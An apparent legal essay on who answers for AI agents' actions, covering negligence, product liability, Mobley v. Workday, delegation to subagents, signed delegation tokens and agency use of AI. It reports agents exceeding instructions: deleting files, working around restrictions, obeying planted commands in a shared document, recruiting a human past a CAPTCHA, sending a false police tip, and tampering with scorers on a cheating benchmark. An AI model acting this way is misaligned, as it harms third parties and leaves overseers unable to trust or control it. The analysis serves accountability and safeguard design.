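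Schneier and Sanders go further and argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. They acknowledge that this might make some uses, such as AI lawyers and doctors, unprofitable, and are content with that.

Negligence also depends on *foreseeability*, and a developer may argue that nobody could have predicted the odd steps by which its agent caused harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a study of US negligence law, argues that courts should not accept this excuse merely because the harm happened in a new or obscure way. Tort law generally requires a defendant to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. The storage company could have foreseen that an agent with permission to delete files would delete the wrong ones, even if no engineer could explain why it deleted the photographer's.

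Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are less willing to assume that AI systems lack intentions. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and formed strategies that nobody had given them, and propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional. Courts would apply the factors to one legal rule at a time, without making the AI a legal person. According to Jones Walker, the purpose is to separate legal status from attribution, so that an AI's conduct can have legal consequences for the people and companies behind it. In the photographer's case, this could matter if she sought *punitive damages*, an extra award that courts generally reserve for deliberate or reckless wrongs. But it seems unfair to punish a company for an intention that nobody in the company had.

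### The developer's liability for a defective product

In the United States, a company that sells a defective product can be liable to anyone the product injures, including people who never bought it. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. Liability for a manufacturing fault is strict, so the maker can be liable even if it was careful. For a design, courts usually weigh the risks against the benefits and ask whether a safer alternative was feasible, which comes close to asking whether the designer was negligent.

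Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, expects plaintiffs to argue that an AI agent's design was defective because it did not require human approval for high-stakes actions. The photographer's best argument is probably that the developer should have taken the inexpensive precaution of building the agent to move files to a recycle bin for 30 days instead of erasing them at once.

The developer could reply that it sells a service. Gabison and Xian explain that American courts usually apply negligence rules to services, and that whether software is a product or a service depends on the facts. They think AI agents resemble services more as they become more autonomous. Oddly, the injured person would then have to prove more as the developer's software did more on its own. American tort law also often denies compensation for purely financial loss, so if a court did not regard the photographer's digital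 files as property, her claim against the developer could fail even if she proved a defect.

The European Union settled some of these points in its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which member states must apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It classes software, including AI systems, as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. Claimants do not have to prove negligence. The court must presume a defect if the product's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely. The maker may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge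 of the time, but member states may remove this defence.

The directive covers the destruction of data only for individuals who do not use the data professionally, so the wedding photographer would get nothing under it for her business archive. A man who lost his family photographs in the same deletion could claim, although the directive leaves much of the compensation for distress to national law. If he could download them again for free, he might have suffered no loss.

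California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute therefore applies to both the developer and the storage company. Baker McKenzie notes that it leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the plaintiff's own share of the fault.

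AB 316 does not make anyone liable by itself, and the photographer would still have to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground. The statute bars the developer from arguing that the agent, not the developer, caused the harm, but the developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. If courts readily accept that argument, the statute will have little effect.

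### *Mobley v. Workday*

American courts have so far tested agency law against an AI vendor mainly in one hiring case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, one at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* explains that the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an "employment agency". He filed a new complaint, arguing among other things that Workday was the employers' agent.

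In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed that theory to proceed. Federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and appeals courts elsewhere had held outside companies liable when employers delegated traditional functions such as hiring to them. Mobley alleged that the employers had let Workday's software reject some applicants and advance others. Lin saw no reason to treat this differently just because software did the work. By contrast, she reasoned, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in the hiring decision.

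She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer conceded that an employer who did not know this could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so it seemed that nobody would be liable unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

The legal agent in *Mobley* is Workday, a company with assets, not its software. The ruling makes an agent liable for its own conduct, whereas the photographer wants to hold a principal liable for its agent's conduct. The ruling rests on the words "any agent" in particular statutes and on the function that employers had handed over to Workday. The judge did not apply the Restatement's test of assent and control, and she noted that Mobley had not alleged that Workday's customers controlled it tightly. A court might therefore be reluctant to extend the ruling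 to the photographer's lost files.

Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Workday's knowledge of its tools' effects was not enough to show intent. The claims of *disparate impact* survived. These require proof that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, but no proof of intent. Discrimination law already has, then, an objective standard of the kind that Ayres and Balkin recommend.

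In 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* notes that Workday may ask the judge to reconsider this once the parties have exchanged evidence. HR Dive reports that Workday then argued that federal age law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, a view two federal appeals courts share. The judge disagreed in March 2026 and let those claims continue, according to Law360's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026).

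On 22 June 2026 the judge in the Workday case also allowed claims under California's discrimination law to proceed, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. She held that Workday can be directly liable for its own part in the employers' hiring, whether or not the employers are liable too. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated.

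### Dividing the loss between companies

More than one company may have contributed to the photographer's loss. Suppose a court finds the developer 60% responsible, because the agent erased files without a recycle bin, and the storage company 40%, because it kept no backup. The court could order the developer to pay $24,000 and the storage company $16,000. Gabison and Xian say that courts dislike dividing damages this way because it is hard to measure each party's contribution, especially when AI agents from several providers have interacted. When judges cannot separate the causes, they turn to *joint and several liability*, under which the photographer can collect the full $40,000 from either company. That company must then try to recover the other's share. The rule protects her if one company is bankrupt, though many American states have restricted it.

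Gabison and Xian note that the cheapest-avoider principle, which Rasmusen applied to unwanted contracts, would often make the developer liable, because users may be unable to find or correct a defect. But the developer cannot predict every use of its product, so it may want to limit its liability by contract. In the photographer's case, the cheapest precaution was probably a backup, which the storage company could have made without understanding the agent.

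Companies can agree in advance who will bear the loss. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's liability, and a *cap* limits how much a party will pay. Frankfurt Kurnit expects businesses to demand indemnities for unauthorised actions by AI agents, and vendors to respond with caps and with clauses that require human oversight. Suppose the storage company pays the photographer $40,000 and claims $24,000 from the developer, but their contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, or $5,000. The storage company bears $35,000 of the loss, although the court found it only 40% responsible. Under a full indemnity, the developer would bear the whole $40,000. The storage company may have bought the agent so that it could run unattended, but if the contract had an oversight clause, running it that way could cancel the indemnity.

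These terms do not bind the photographer, who never signed them. She can still sue the developer for her whole loss if she has a valid claim in tort.

### One deletion under four rules

The choice of rule matters most when nobody was careless. Suppose the storage company did keep a backup, but the backup failed for reasons the company could not have prevented, and both companies had tested the agent properly.

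| Rule | What the photographer must prove | Who bears the $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law, if the court holds the software to a human standard | A clerk who made the same deletion at work would have been careless | The storage company |
| Negligence | One of the companies failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the loss | The photographer |
| Strict liability for using an AI agent | The agent's deletion caused the loss | The storage company |
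| Product liability | A defect in the agent caused the loss, and the law covers business files | Usually the photographer |

The result under agency law depends on whether courts will hold software to a human standard, which they have not clearly done. If they refuse, the photographer can claim only for negligence, unless she can rely on a duty that the company could not delegate. Strict liability is even less likely at present, because American courts mostly reserve it for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Gabison and Xian suggest that judges might extend it to groups of interacting AI agents if these harm outsiders too often.

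In Europe, the table would be different for the man who lost his family photographs. Under the new directive, the developer would be liable to him if the agent was less safe than people were entitled to expect, even if the developer had been careful.

The photographer's contract with the storage company could matter more than any of these rules, because it may limit the company's liability to the fees she paid in the past year, say $240. A court might refuse to enforce that limit, for example if the company had been grossly negligent. Otherwise, she would bear the other $39,760 herself and have a strong reason to sue the developer, with whom she has no contract. The European directive bars a developer from using contract terms to exclude or limit its liability to the man with the family photographs.

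## May an AI agent pass its authority to another agent?

The agent that deleted the photographer's archive worked alone, but many AI agents pass parts of a job to other AI agents, or occasionally to people. An orchestra's manager might tell an AI agent to arrange a three-day tour for 40 musicians, spend at most $12,000 and make only refundable bookings. The agent could start one AI agent to find coaches, another to book a hotel and a third to order meals. It might also pay a local person to inspect the hotel and sign its paper contract. The manager chose only the first agent. Agency law would presume that a human tour organiser had no right to delegate her work like this without asking.

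### A delegate may not delegate

Lawyers often state the rule in Latin, *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate cannot delegate". A British court applied it in *Catlin v. Bell* (1815), which Kreft retells in *Non Potest Delegari*. A woman gave a ship's master some millinery to sell for her in the West Indies. He could not sell it there, so he passed it to someone else to sell in Caracas, where an earthquake destroyed it. The court held the master responsible, even though he may have been trying to find her a better market. The woman had placed "a special confidence" in him, so he had no right to hand her goods to another person or send them to a new destination.

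The rule exists because a principal chooses an agent for her skill and honesty, and knows nothing about a stranger to whom the agent might pass the work. The same reasoning appears in the Massachusetts case *Brewster v. Hobart* (1834), in which a general agent let another man sign a note in his principals' name. The rule can also affect outsiders. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Warner v. Martin* (1850), a merchant took goods from a factor, an agent who sells other people's goods, knowing that the factor was about to fail. The owner could reclaim the goods for that reason alone, but the court added that the merchant had bought them from the factor's clerk, and that a factor cannot delegate his authority without the owner's consent.

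The rule was only a presumption, and it applied to tasks that called for discretion. In *The Fiduciary Social Contract* (2021), the law professor Gary Lawson lists three exceptions from the eighteenth century. An agent could appoint someone else if the principal had specifically authorised it, if custom allowed it, or if the job required it. Kreft mentions a further exception for tasks that need little judgment, so the shipmaster could surely have told a sailor to carry the boxes ashore.

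The authorities differed on whether trade custom alone could show that an agent had authority to use a second agent. *Brewster* quotes a textbook that required the principal's express assent whatever the custom, though a principal who knew of the custom and did not object might have assented by her silence. By contrast, under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Wilson & Co. v. Smith* (1845), a court may infer this authority from the usual course of trade or the nature of the transaction.

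### Subagents and the people who appoint them

Section 3.15 of the Restatement calls the second delegate a *subagent* and makes the appointing agent responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Kolt explains that an agent can typically appoint a subagent only if the principal's words or actions give the agent reason to believe that she consents, or if the agent must act to protect her interests in an emergency and cannot reach her.

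A properly appointed subagent can bind the principal. If the tour organiser has permission to use an assistant, and he books a hotel within her instructions, the orchestra must pay for the rooms. *Liability and Delegation*, from legalguide.ie, explains that under Irish law this doesn't require a contract between the orchestra and the assistant. The organiser is responsible for paying him. If she had no authority to appoint him, the hotel would have to rely on apparent authority or ratification to hold the orchestra to the booking.

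The organiser answers to the orchestra for the assistant's mistakes because the orchestra hired her, not him. Otherwise she could keep her fee, pass the work to the cheapest person available and disclaim the result. She does not necessarily answer to anyone else. For example, under *Section 2351* of the California Civil Code, an agent is not responsible to third persons for the acts of a lawfully appointed subagent. The principal can sometimes pursue the subagent directly. In *Wilson*, the court allowed a principal to recover money that a subagent had collected for it.

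Not everyone an agent brings in is a subagent. The company that drives the musicians is a supplier. If the organiser recommends an assistant and the orchestra hires him itself, he is the orchestra's own agent, and the organiser is normally liable only if she recommended him carelessly.

### Does using the product imply consent?

Few users will think to give explicit permission to use other agents, so a court would usually have to decide whether they had implicitly consented. Kolt points out that AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could already create additional agents. If a provider advertises its product as a team of AI agents, a manager who buys it has presumably accepted that they will share the work. Even without such advertising, splitting a task among copies of one model hardly conflicts with the reason for the rule, because each copy has the same training as the agent the manager chose.

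Consent is harder to infer when the agent passes the hotel search to another company's agent. The manager may have picked the product because she trusts its provider with the musicians' passport numbers, and she may never have heard of the other company. The provider could follow *Wilson* and argue that AI agents commonly call on outside agents, so she consented to this by using an AI agent. On the stricter view in *Brewster*, her silence would count as consent only if she knew of the practice. The stricter view seems better while the practice is new, and a provider could satisfy it by asking users during set-up which outside agents its product may use.

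The emergency exception will rarely apply, because an AI agent can usually message its user within seconds. It might apply if the coach company cancelled at 3 a.m., the manager did not answer, and the only coaches left were available through another company's agent.

Kolt also asks whether an AI agent should be able to appoint human subagents. In tests that OpenAI described in 2023, researchers used its GPT-4 model to recruit an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Implied authority extends only to what the principal would reasonably want, and a user may not want to pay someone to get past a website's barrier, even though the task takes little judgment and so might seem to fall under the exception for mechanical work. Kolt cites a related warning that an agent forbidden to do something could email a person and persuade them to do it.

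It is easier to justify paying a local worker to sign a hotel contract that the manager has already approved. If the worker also chooses the hotel, he is exercising the judgment that the manager entrusted to the agent.

### Who is the appointing agent?

Section 3.15 assumes that the appointing agent is a person who can be held to account. If the local worker signed for the wrong week and the orchestra lost a $2,000 deposit, a human organiser would have to compensate the orchestra and could then try to recover the money from the worker, but an AI agent cannot owe the orchestra anything.

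A court that treats the AI agent as a tool would probably find that the orchestra hired the worker itself, through its software. The manager could not object that she never agreed to a second delegation, because legally there was only one. The orchestra could also sue only the worker, who may have earned $40 for the job and may not know who he was working for.

The orchestra is better off if a company has agreed to arrange the tour and uses AI agents to do it. The company is then the legal agent, as LitAI is for its author, and the worker is its subagent. The company is responsible to the orchestra for the $2,000. But it may reply that it only supplied software. Cheong and colleagues note that the user has no contract with most of the companies that shape an AI agent's behaviour. A court would probably first ask what the company that sold the service to the orchestra had promised to do.

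Kolt also asks whether a subagent should report only to the AI agent or also to the human principal. If the worker finds the hotel closed for repairs and tells only the software, the orchestra has probably received the message legally, because the software is its tool, but the manager may not find out until the coach arrives.

### How limits change at each hand-off

The manager set a budget of $12,000 and asked for refundable bookings. Suppose the first agent tells each of its three helpers that the budget is $12,000. Each helper can follow that instruction while together they spend $36,000. The first agent also leaves out the word "refundable", so the hotel agent is still following its instructions when it pays $7,000 for rooms that the orchestra cannot cancel.

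A human agent cannot give a subagent more authority than she has. The non-refundable booking would therefore bind the orchestra only through apparent authority or ratification. But if the helpers are all the orchestra's tools, the booking is the orchestra's own and binds it despite the lost instruction. If the hotel agent belongs to another company, it is less clear whose booking it is. Under UNCITRAL's Model Law, a court would look for the person with the strongest link to the booking, probably still the orchestra.

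In research on organisations, a subordinate's *zone of indifference* is the range of instructions that she carries out without questioning them. Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to AI agents, whose zone is wide because they generally comply unless a request breaks a safety rule or a system instruction. In a long chain of delegation, each agent can pass on a small misunderstanding without noticing it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, even if it looks safe.

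They also propose that an agent pass on only the permissions a subtask needs. The first agent could give its helpers $4,000 for coaches, $6,000 for the hotel and $2,000 for meals, so the payment of $7,000 would fail. This works well for money, but an instruction to find somewhere quiet is harder to express as a permission and easier to lose when one agent paraphrases it for the next. The proposal also covers limits on which permissions an agent may pass on, since an agent that is good at booking hotels may be a poor judge of which other agents to trust.

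Outsiders can also widen an agent's scope. Cheong and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents followed commands planted in a document that outsiders could edit, and went on to attack other agents, remove users and send unauthorised emails. An agent further down a chain could easily mistake such a command for an ordinary request from the agent that appointed it. Cancelling a task can also be difficult. If the manager calls off the tour but stops only the first agent, the hotel agent may carry on booking.

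### Liability along the chain

Tomašev and colleagues would make liability follow the contracts. Suppose the tour provider's agent uses a hotel-booking company's agent, which makes an error that costs the orchestra money. The orchestra would claim from the tour provider, which could not avoid liability by blaming the booking company but could claim from it in turn. This is much the same as applying section 3.15 at every link. But the scheme can compensate the orchestra only if a person or company with money is responsible for the agents. If all the helper agents run on one provider's system, adding more of them to the chain doesn't give the orchestra anyone else to sue.

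A user also cannot be expected to check agents five or six steps down the chain. Tomašev and colleagues suggest *liability firebreaks*, points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the user for new authority. In practice, a provider or an insurer would have to accept that liability. If it covered losses that were nobody's fault, it would protect the orchestra even better than section 3.15 does.

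Asking the user again is closer to the traditional rule, because she can refuse a delegate she does not know. But her approval could become a formality if the requests come too often, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that in a badly designed system a person can serve mainly to absorb the blame. A court might treat each of 60 hurried clicks on "approve" as the manager's consent.

### From shipmasters to legislatures

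Lawson argues that the rule against redelegation also limits public power. In *A Great Power of Attorney* (2017), he and Guy Seidman read the US Constitution as a kind of *fiduciary instrument*, a document by which a principal entrusts powers to others. On their reading, the people are the principal and Congress is one of their agents. Lawson thinks that readers in the 1780s would have recognised the form, because sudden deaths and unreliable communication meant that most people dealt with executors, guardians or other agents. He thinks they would have assumed that the usual rules applied, so that Congress must exercise its discretion over legislation itself unless one of the exceptions applies.

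The exception for necessity could make the rule meaningless, since a legislature can claim to need experts for almost anything. Lawson would have the legislature ask whether experts can fill the gaps in its knowledge, and whether the ones it has picked will apply their expertise or use it as cover for other goals. Kreft is stricter, and would let Congress delegate fact-finding and choices about enforcement, but never the power to make rules that coerce citizens. The Supreme Court enforces a far looser limit.

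The main objection is that a constitution does not create the kind of relationship the private rule was made for. Bray and Miller (2020), in *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism*, argue that scholars who read the Constitution this way misjudge which relationships are fiduciary and take philosophers such as Plato and Locke too literally. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, stresses the danger of anachronism, because much of what lawyers now call fiduciary law developed after 1787.

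Lawson concedes that the Constitution is only partly a fiduciary instrument, since an ordinary one cannot bind people who never signed it. The concession is significant because the woman in *Catlin* chose the shipmaster herself and could have given her hats to someone else, whereas a citizen must obey Congress whether or not she voted for any of its members. Kreft answers that the people gave lawmaking to Congress because of its qualities as an institution. That is a good reason for Congress to make the important choices itself, but it does not depend on *Catlin*.

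The history of the maxim is also in dispute. Duff and Whiteside's *Delegata Potestas Non Potest Delegari* (1929) questioned whether it originally had the broad meaning that American lawyers gave it. Lawson replies that what matters is what founding-era lawyers believed, even if they were wrong. But the limit on Congress may not depend on the analogy. Wurman's *Nondelegation at the Founding* argues that the founding generation believed Congress could not delegate its legislative power and disagreed only about how to apply that principle. Other historians reject this, pointing to dozens of early statutes that gave officials broad power to make binding rules.

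## Can limits on an AI agent's authority be built in and proved afterwards?

To apply the rules on authority, mistake and subagents, a court needs to know what the principal authorised, what the third party could see and what the agent did. People often remember these things differently. With an AI agent, software can record them as they happen and block acts the principal has not permitted.

### Stating a limit and enforcing it

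The firm that wanted at most 100 chairs, at up to $200 each, put those limits in an instruction. A model processes an instruction along with the rest of its input, and may misread or disregard it. Desai and Riedl mention a security researcher at Meta whose AI agent, OpenClaw, deleted messages, ignoring her instructions about archiving her email.

The firm could instead enforce a limit with ordinary software outside the model. A payment card with a $20,000 cap would decline the $28,500 order for 150 chairs, however the model had interpreted its instructions. But the cap would still let the agent buy 105 chairs at $190 each, for a total of $19,950. To enforce the 100-chair limit itself, the firm's purchasing system would have to check the quantity on each order and reject anything above 100.

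South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, distinguish limits on resources, such as files and accounts, from limits on tasks, which are harder to turn into exact rules. They would guide the agent in plain language and rely on resource permissions to contain it if it misunderstands or a stranger tricks it.

One proposal would let people without technical training write these permissions. A user types that the agent may work in one project's folders but may not open the financial ones. A language model turns this into exact rules that name each folder, the user corrects and approves them, and conventional software enforces them. The approval step is the weak point, because a user may miss one wrong folder in a long list.

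An enforced limit can also be narrower than the authority a human agent would have. Permission to buy chairs ordinarily includes permission to pay for their delivery, but a card capped at the price of the chairs would decline a $300 delivery charge.

### A grant that the supplier can check

A supplier cannot see a private spending cap, so South and colleagues want an agent to carry proof of its limits that the supplier's computer can verify. Their design extends two existing protocols. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service access to her data on another, such as letting an online calendar read her flight bookings. OpenID Connect lets a website rely on another company, such as Google, to confirm who she is.

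The design relies on *digital signatures*. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it, and the check fails if someone has altered the signed text. For the chairs, it would work like this:

1. The firm's office manager logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed *ID token*, a small file that identifies her.
2. She registers the AI agent with the same provider, or the agent's vendor does so automatically. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps details of its capabilities and known limitations.
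3. She signs a *delegation token*, which refers to the other two tokens and so ties the grant to one person and one agent. It might allow up to 100 chairs at $200 each and expire on Friday. It can also include an address where the supplier can find out whether she has withdrawn it.
4. The agent presents the tokens with its order. The supplier's system confirms that they are genuine and current, then compares the order with the limits. It accepts an order for 100 chairs and rejects one for 150.

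The fourth step depends on the supplier. South and colleagues acknowledge that limits enforced by an outside party can fail if that party is unreliable. The supplier also earns more from 150 chairs than from 100, so its main reason to check is the risk that a court will not enforce the larger order.

The tokens also do not show whether the office manager herself may buy furniture for the firm. She is a legal agent too, and proving her identity does not establish her authority. To address this, a firm could run its own identity system and record what each employee may approve.

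Most agents do not yet carry anything like this. According to *AI Identity* (2026), when OAuth is applied to agents without changes, an agent either reuses its owner's token, as if it were the owner, or holds a long-lasting key with overly broad access. Both make it harder to establish later who did what. OAuth is also designed for a single hand-off, from a user to one service. If the orchestra's travel agent passes the hotel search to another company's agent, which passes it on again, no production-ready standard lets the hotel trace the permission back to the orchestra's manager. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a format for such chains, but it will help only if hotels and other services adopt it.

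South and colleagues suggest a further safeguard for these hand-offs, in which the second agent replies with a structured statement of the limits as it interpreted them, and the user or the first agent approves it before work begins. This might have prevented the orchestra's non-refundable hotel booking, because the reply would have lacked the word "refundable".

### Payment mandates and NIST's project

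Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, applies a similar idea to shopping. Its signed records are called *mandates*. In the first published version, a user who is present signs a *cart mandate* for the exact items and price. A user who will be away signs an *intent mandate* in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. A *payment mandate* then lets the bank and the card network know that an AI agent was involved.

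A cart mandate leaves little room for argument about authority. An office manager who signed one for 150 chairs approved that purchase, even if she did not read the mandate carefully. An intent mandate is closer to the delegation token, because the agent still makes choices within the limits. The mandates cover only purchases, whereas a delegation token could also govern access to medical records or a company's files. But banks and shops already have procedures for disputed payments, and a mandate could serve as evidence in them.

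In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security guidance is widely used, published a concept paper for a possible project on AI agents. The project would demonstrate how organisations can use existing standards, including OAuth, to identify agents, control what they may do and link their actions to a responsible person. The concept paper is not binding, but if NIST eventually publishes a practical guide, someone harmed by an AI agent could cite the guide as evidence of the precautions that a careful company would have taken.

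### Do interfaces discipline software better than law disciplines people?

Desai and Riedl think such limits can be built in and proved afterwards. Their argument rests on the *application programming interface*, or API, which defines the requests that one program will accept from another. A shop's API might require a product number, an address, card details and a login, and reject any order that lacks one of them. An AI agent cannot buy anything through an API unless the seller's system accepts the order, whereas a human agent can ignore her instructions and the law can only penalise her afterwards.

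Desai and Riedl test this with the example of Marla, a historian who asks an AI agent to acquire references on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book for $24 million, because two sellers' pricing programs have been raising their prices in response to each other. (A book about flies did reach that price on Amazon in 2011.) The agent places the order, but the card company declines the payment because it exceeds Marla's credit limit. For smaller purchases, she could set up alerts or dispute the charge later. They add that shops and banks can turn away an AI company whose agents cause too many returns, which gives the company a reason to prevent errors.

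These protections work well against absurd purchases. But a credit limit reflects what Marla can pay, which may be far more than she meant to spend. If her limit were $10,000 and the book cost $6,000, the payment would go through. She could dispute the charge, but someone would have to decide whether an honest bookseller should bear the cost of her vague instruction.

Limits are harder to build into agents that use a browser as a person would. Such an agent works from images of the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard, so it can use almost any site its user can, including sites that offer no API for the task. Desai and Riedl accept this, and also that OpenClaw can run any command its user could type. But they argue that the agent must still log in and pay, and that most commercial models have had safety training, which makes them hard to use for harmful ends.

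That is a better answer to criminals than to an agent that exceeds its authority. The user has usually given the agent her own login, so the shop's system treats the agent as an ordinary customer and cannot apply limits it has not received. Shops may also struggle to keep such agents out. Amazon's technical barrier against Perplexity's shopping agent worked only briefly. For browser agents, the interface will work as Desai and Riedl hope only if the agent identifies itself and the shop asks for its grant of authority.

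### Evidence of agents going too far

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions its Claude models took during tests and the company's own work. The models ran commands on an outside server, worked around restrictions on data and on one of their own tools, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

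On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. It was working through a test in which it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one page had a police form for tips about the case. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description, although the site did not describe the killer. A spam filter caught the message before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police said such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

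Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions, as Anthropic put it, "did not rule out form submissions" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). A human agent with the same instructions would still have had no actual authority to send the tip, because nobody could reasonably think Anthropic wanted to mislead a murder investigation. Software permissions cannot fill such a gap, since they enforce only the rules someone has written. Anthropic could have blocked every form, but then the model could not have used a search box. The police website could not easily have screened out the model either, because a tip line has to accept messages from strangers.

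The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A record of an agent's actions is useful only if someone examines it. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The company's examples come from tests and internal use, so they do not show how often Claude exceeds its instructions when customers use it.

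The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model faces 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating can mean tampering with the software that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

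OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Because the rates differ so much, a company that gives an agent access to other people's files may have to explain why it chose a model with a high rate of cheating.

The rates are averages over scenarios that Gray Swan designed, so they do not predict how often an agent will cheat in a particular office. A model could score 8% by cheating every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23. Cheating is also different from exceeding authority. An agent that misread a limit of 100 as 150 would exceed its authority but would probably not count as cheating. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious ones. That view is plausible, but the test does not show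 whether it is correct.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a definition closer to the legal question, under which a model cheats if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute has a language model search the full record of each run for such behaviour. It treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the search can miss cases, which suggests that an agent can exceed its authority undetected even when the log is complete.

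### The chair order with a signed grant

South and colleagues expect verifiable grants to reduce the need for apparent authority, because a supplier could confirm an agent's permission instead of relying on appearances. In the dispute over the chairs, the effect of a grant would depend on what it contained and who had seen it.

A signed and dated grant for 100 chairs would be strong evidence of the actual authority the firm had given the agent, but it would not be conclusive, because a court would also consider the firm's other instructions. If the office manager had later typed "make it 150", the agent would have had actual authority to buy 150, even though the supplier's system would have rejected the order until she signed a new grant.

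The grant would affect apparent authority only if the supplier had received it. A grant that the firm kept in its files would have no more effect than a secret instruction.

A generous grant could leave the firm worse off than no grant. To avoid interruptions, the office manager might sign a grant for furniture worth up to $50,000 and mention the limit of 100 chairs only in her instruction to the agent. If the agent then ordered 150 chairs, the supplier would check the grant, see that the order was well within it and deliver them. Because the grant would be the firm's own statement to the supplier, the firm would find it hard to argue that the supplier should have doubted it.

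The supplier might also have failed to check a grant that it could have checked. An automatic check takes almost no effort, unlike a call to the firm. While grants remain rare, the absence of one should not make a supplier suspicious, but if they become common, a court may find it unreasonable to accept a large order from an AI agent without one.

If a court regarded the AI agent as a tool, it would not ask about the agent's authority, but the grant could still matter. South and colleagues compare the grant to the security procedures that parties can agree on under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. If the firm and the supplier had agreed that the supplier would check every order against the grant, and the supplier skipped the check, the firm could probably avoid the order for 150 chairs under the Act's rule on errors.

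A grant does not protect the firm against a bad order within its limits. If a stranger's hidden command led the agent to buy 80 chairs the firm did not need, every signature would be valid and every check would pass. The supplier could use the grant to show that the firm had authorised the purchase.

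## May a US agency hand a decision to an AI system?

Suppose a federal statute requires the director of a fisheries agency to grant permits for fish farms in coastal waters, unless a farm would significantly harm wild fish. The agency receives 2,000 applications a year and has 12 biologists to read them. The director wants an AI agent to read each application, weigh the evidence, and grant or refuse the permit.

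The director's power came from Congress and she holds it only on the terms of the statute, so a signed record of the AI agent's limits would not settle whether she may hand the agent a decision. A court might have to consider whether Congress could give the agency this power at all, whether any of it may go to someone outside the government, and whether the director may let anyone else exercise it for her. Each question has its own test, so an arrangement can pass one and fail another.

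### What Congress must decide for itself

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. The *nondelegation doctrine* limits how much of it Congress may hand to others, but the limit is loose. In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let the president adjust tariffs to match differences in production costs, because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the test is whether Congress has made clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. The Court has accepted even a power to set "fair and equitable" prices.

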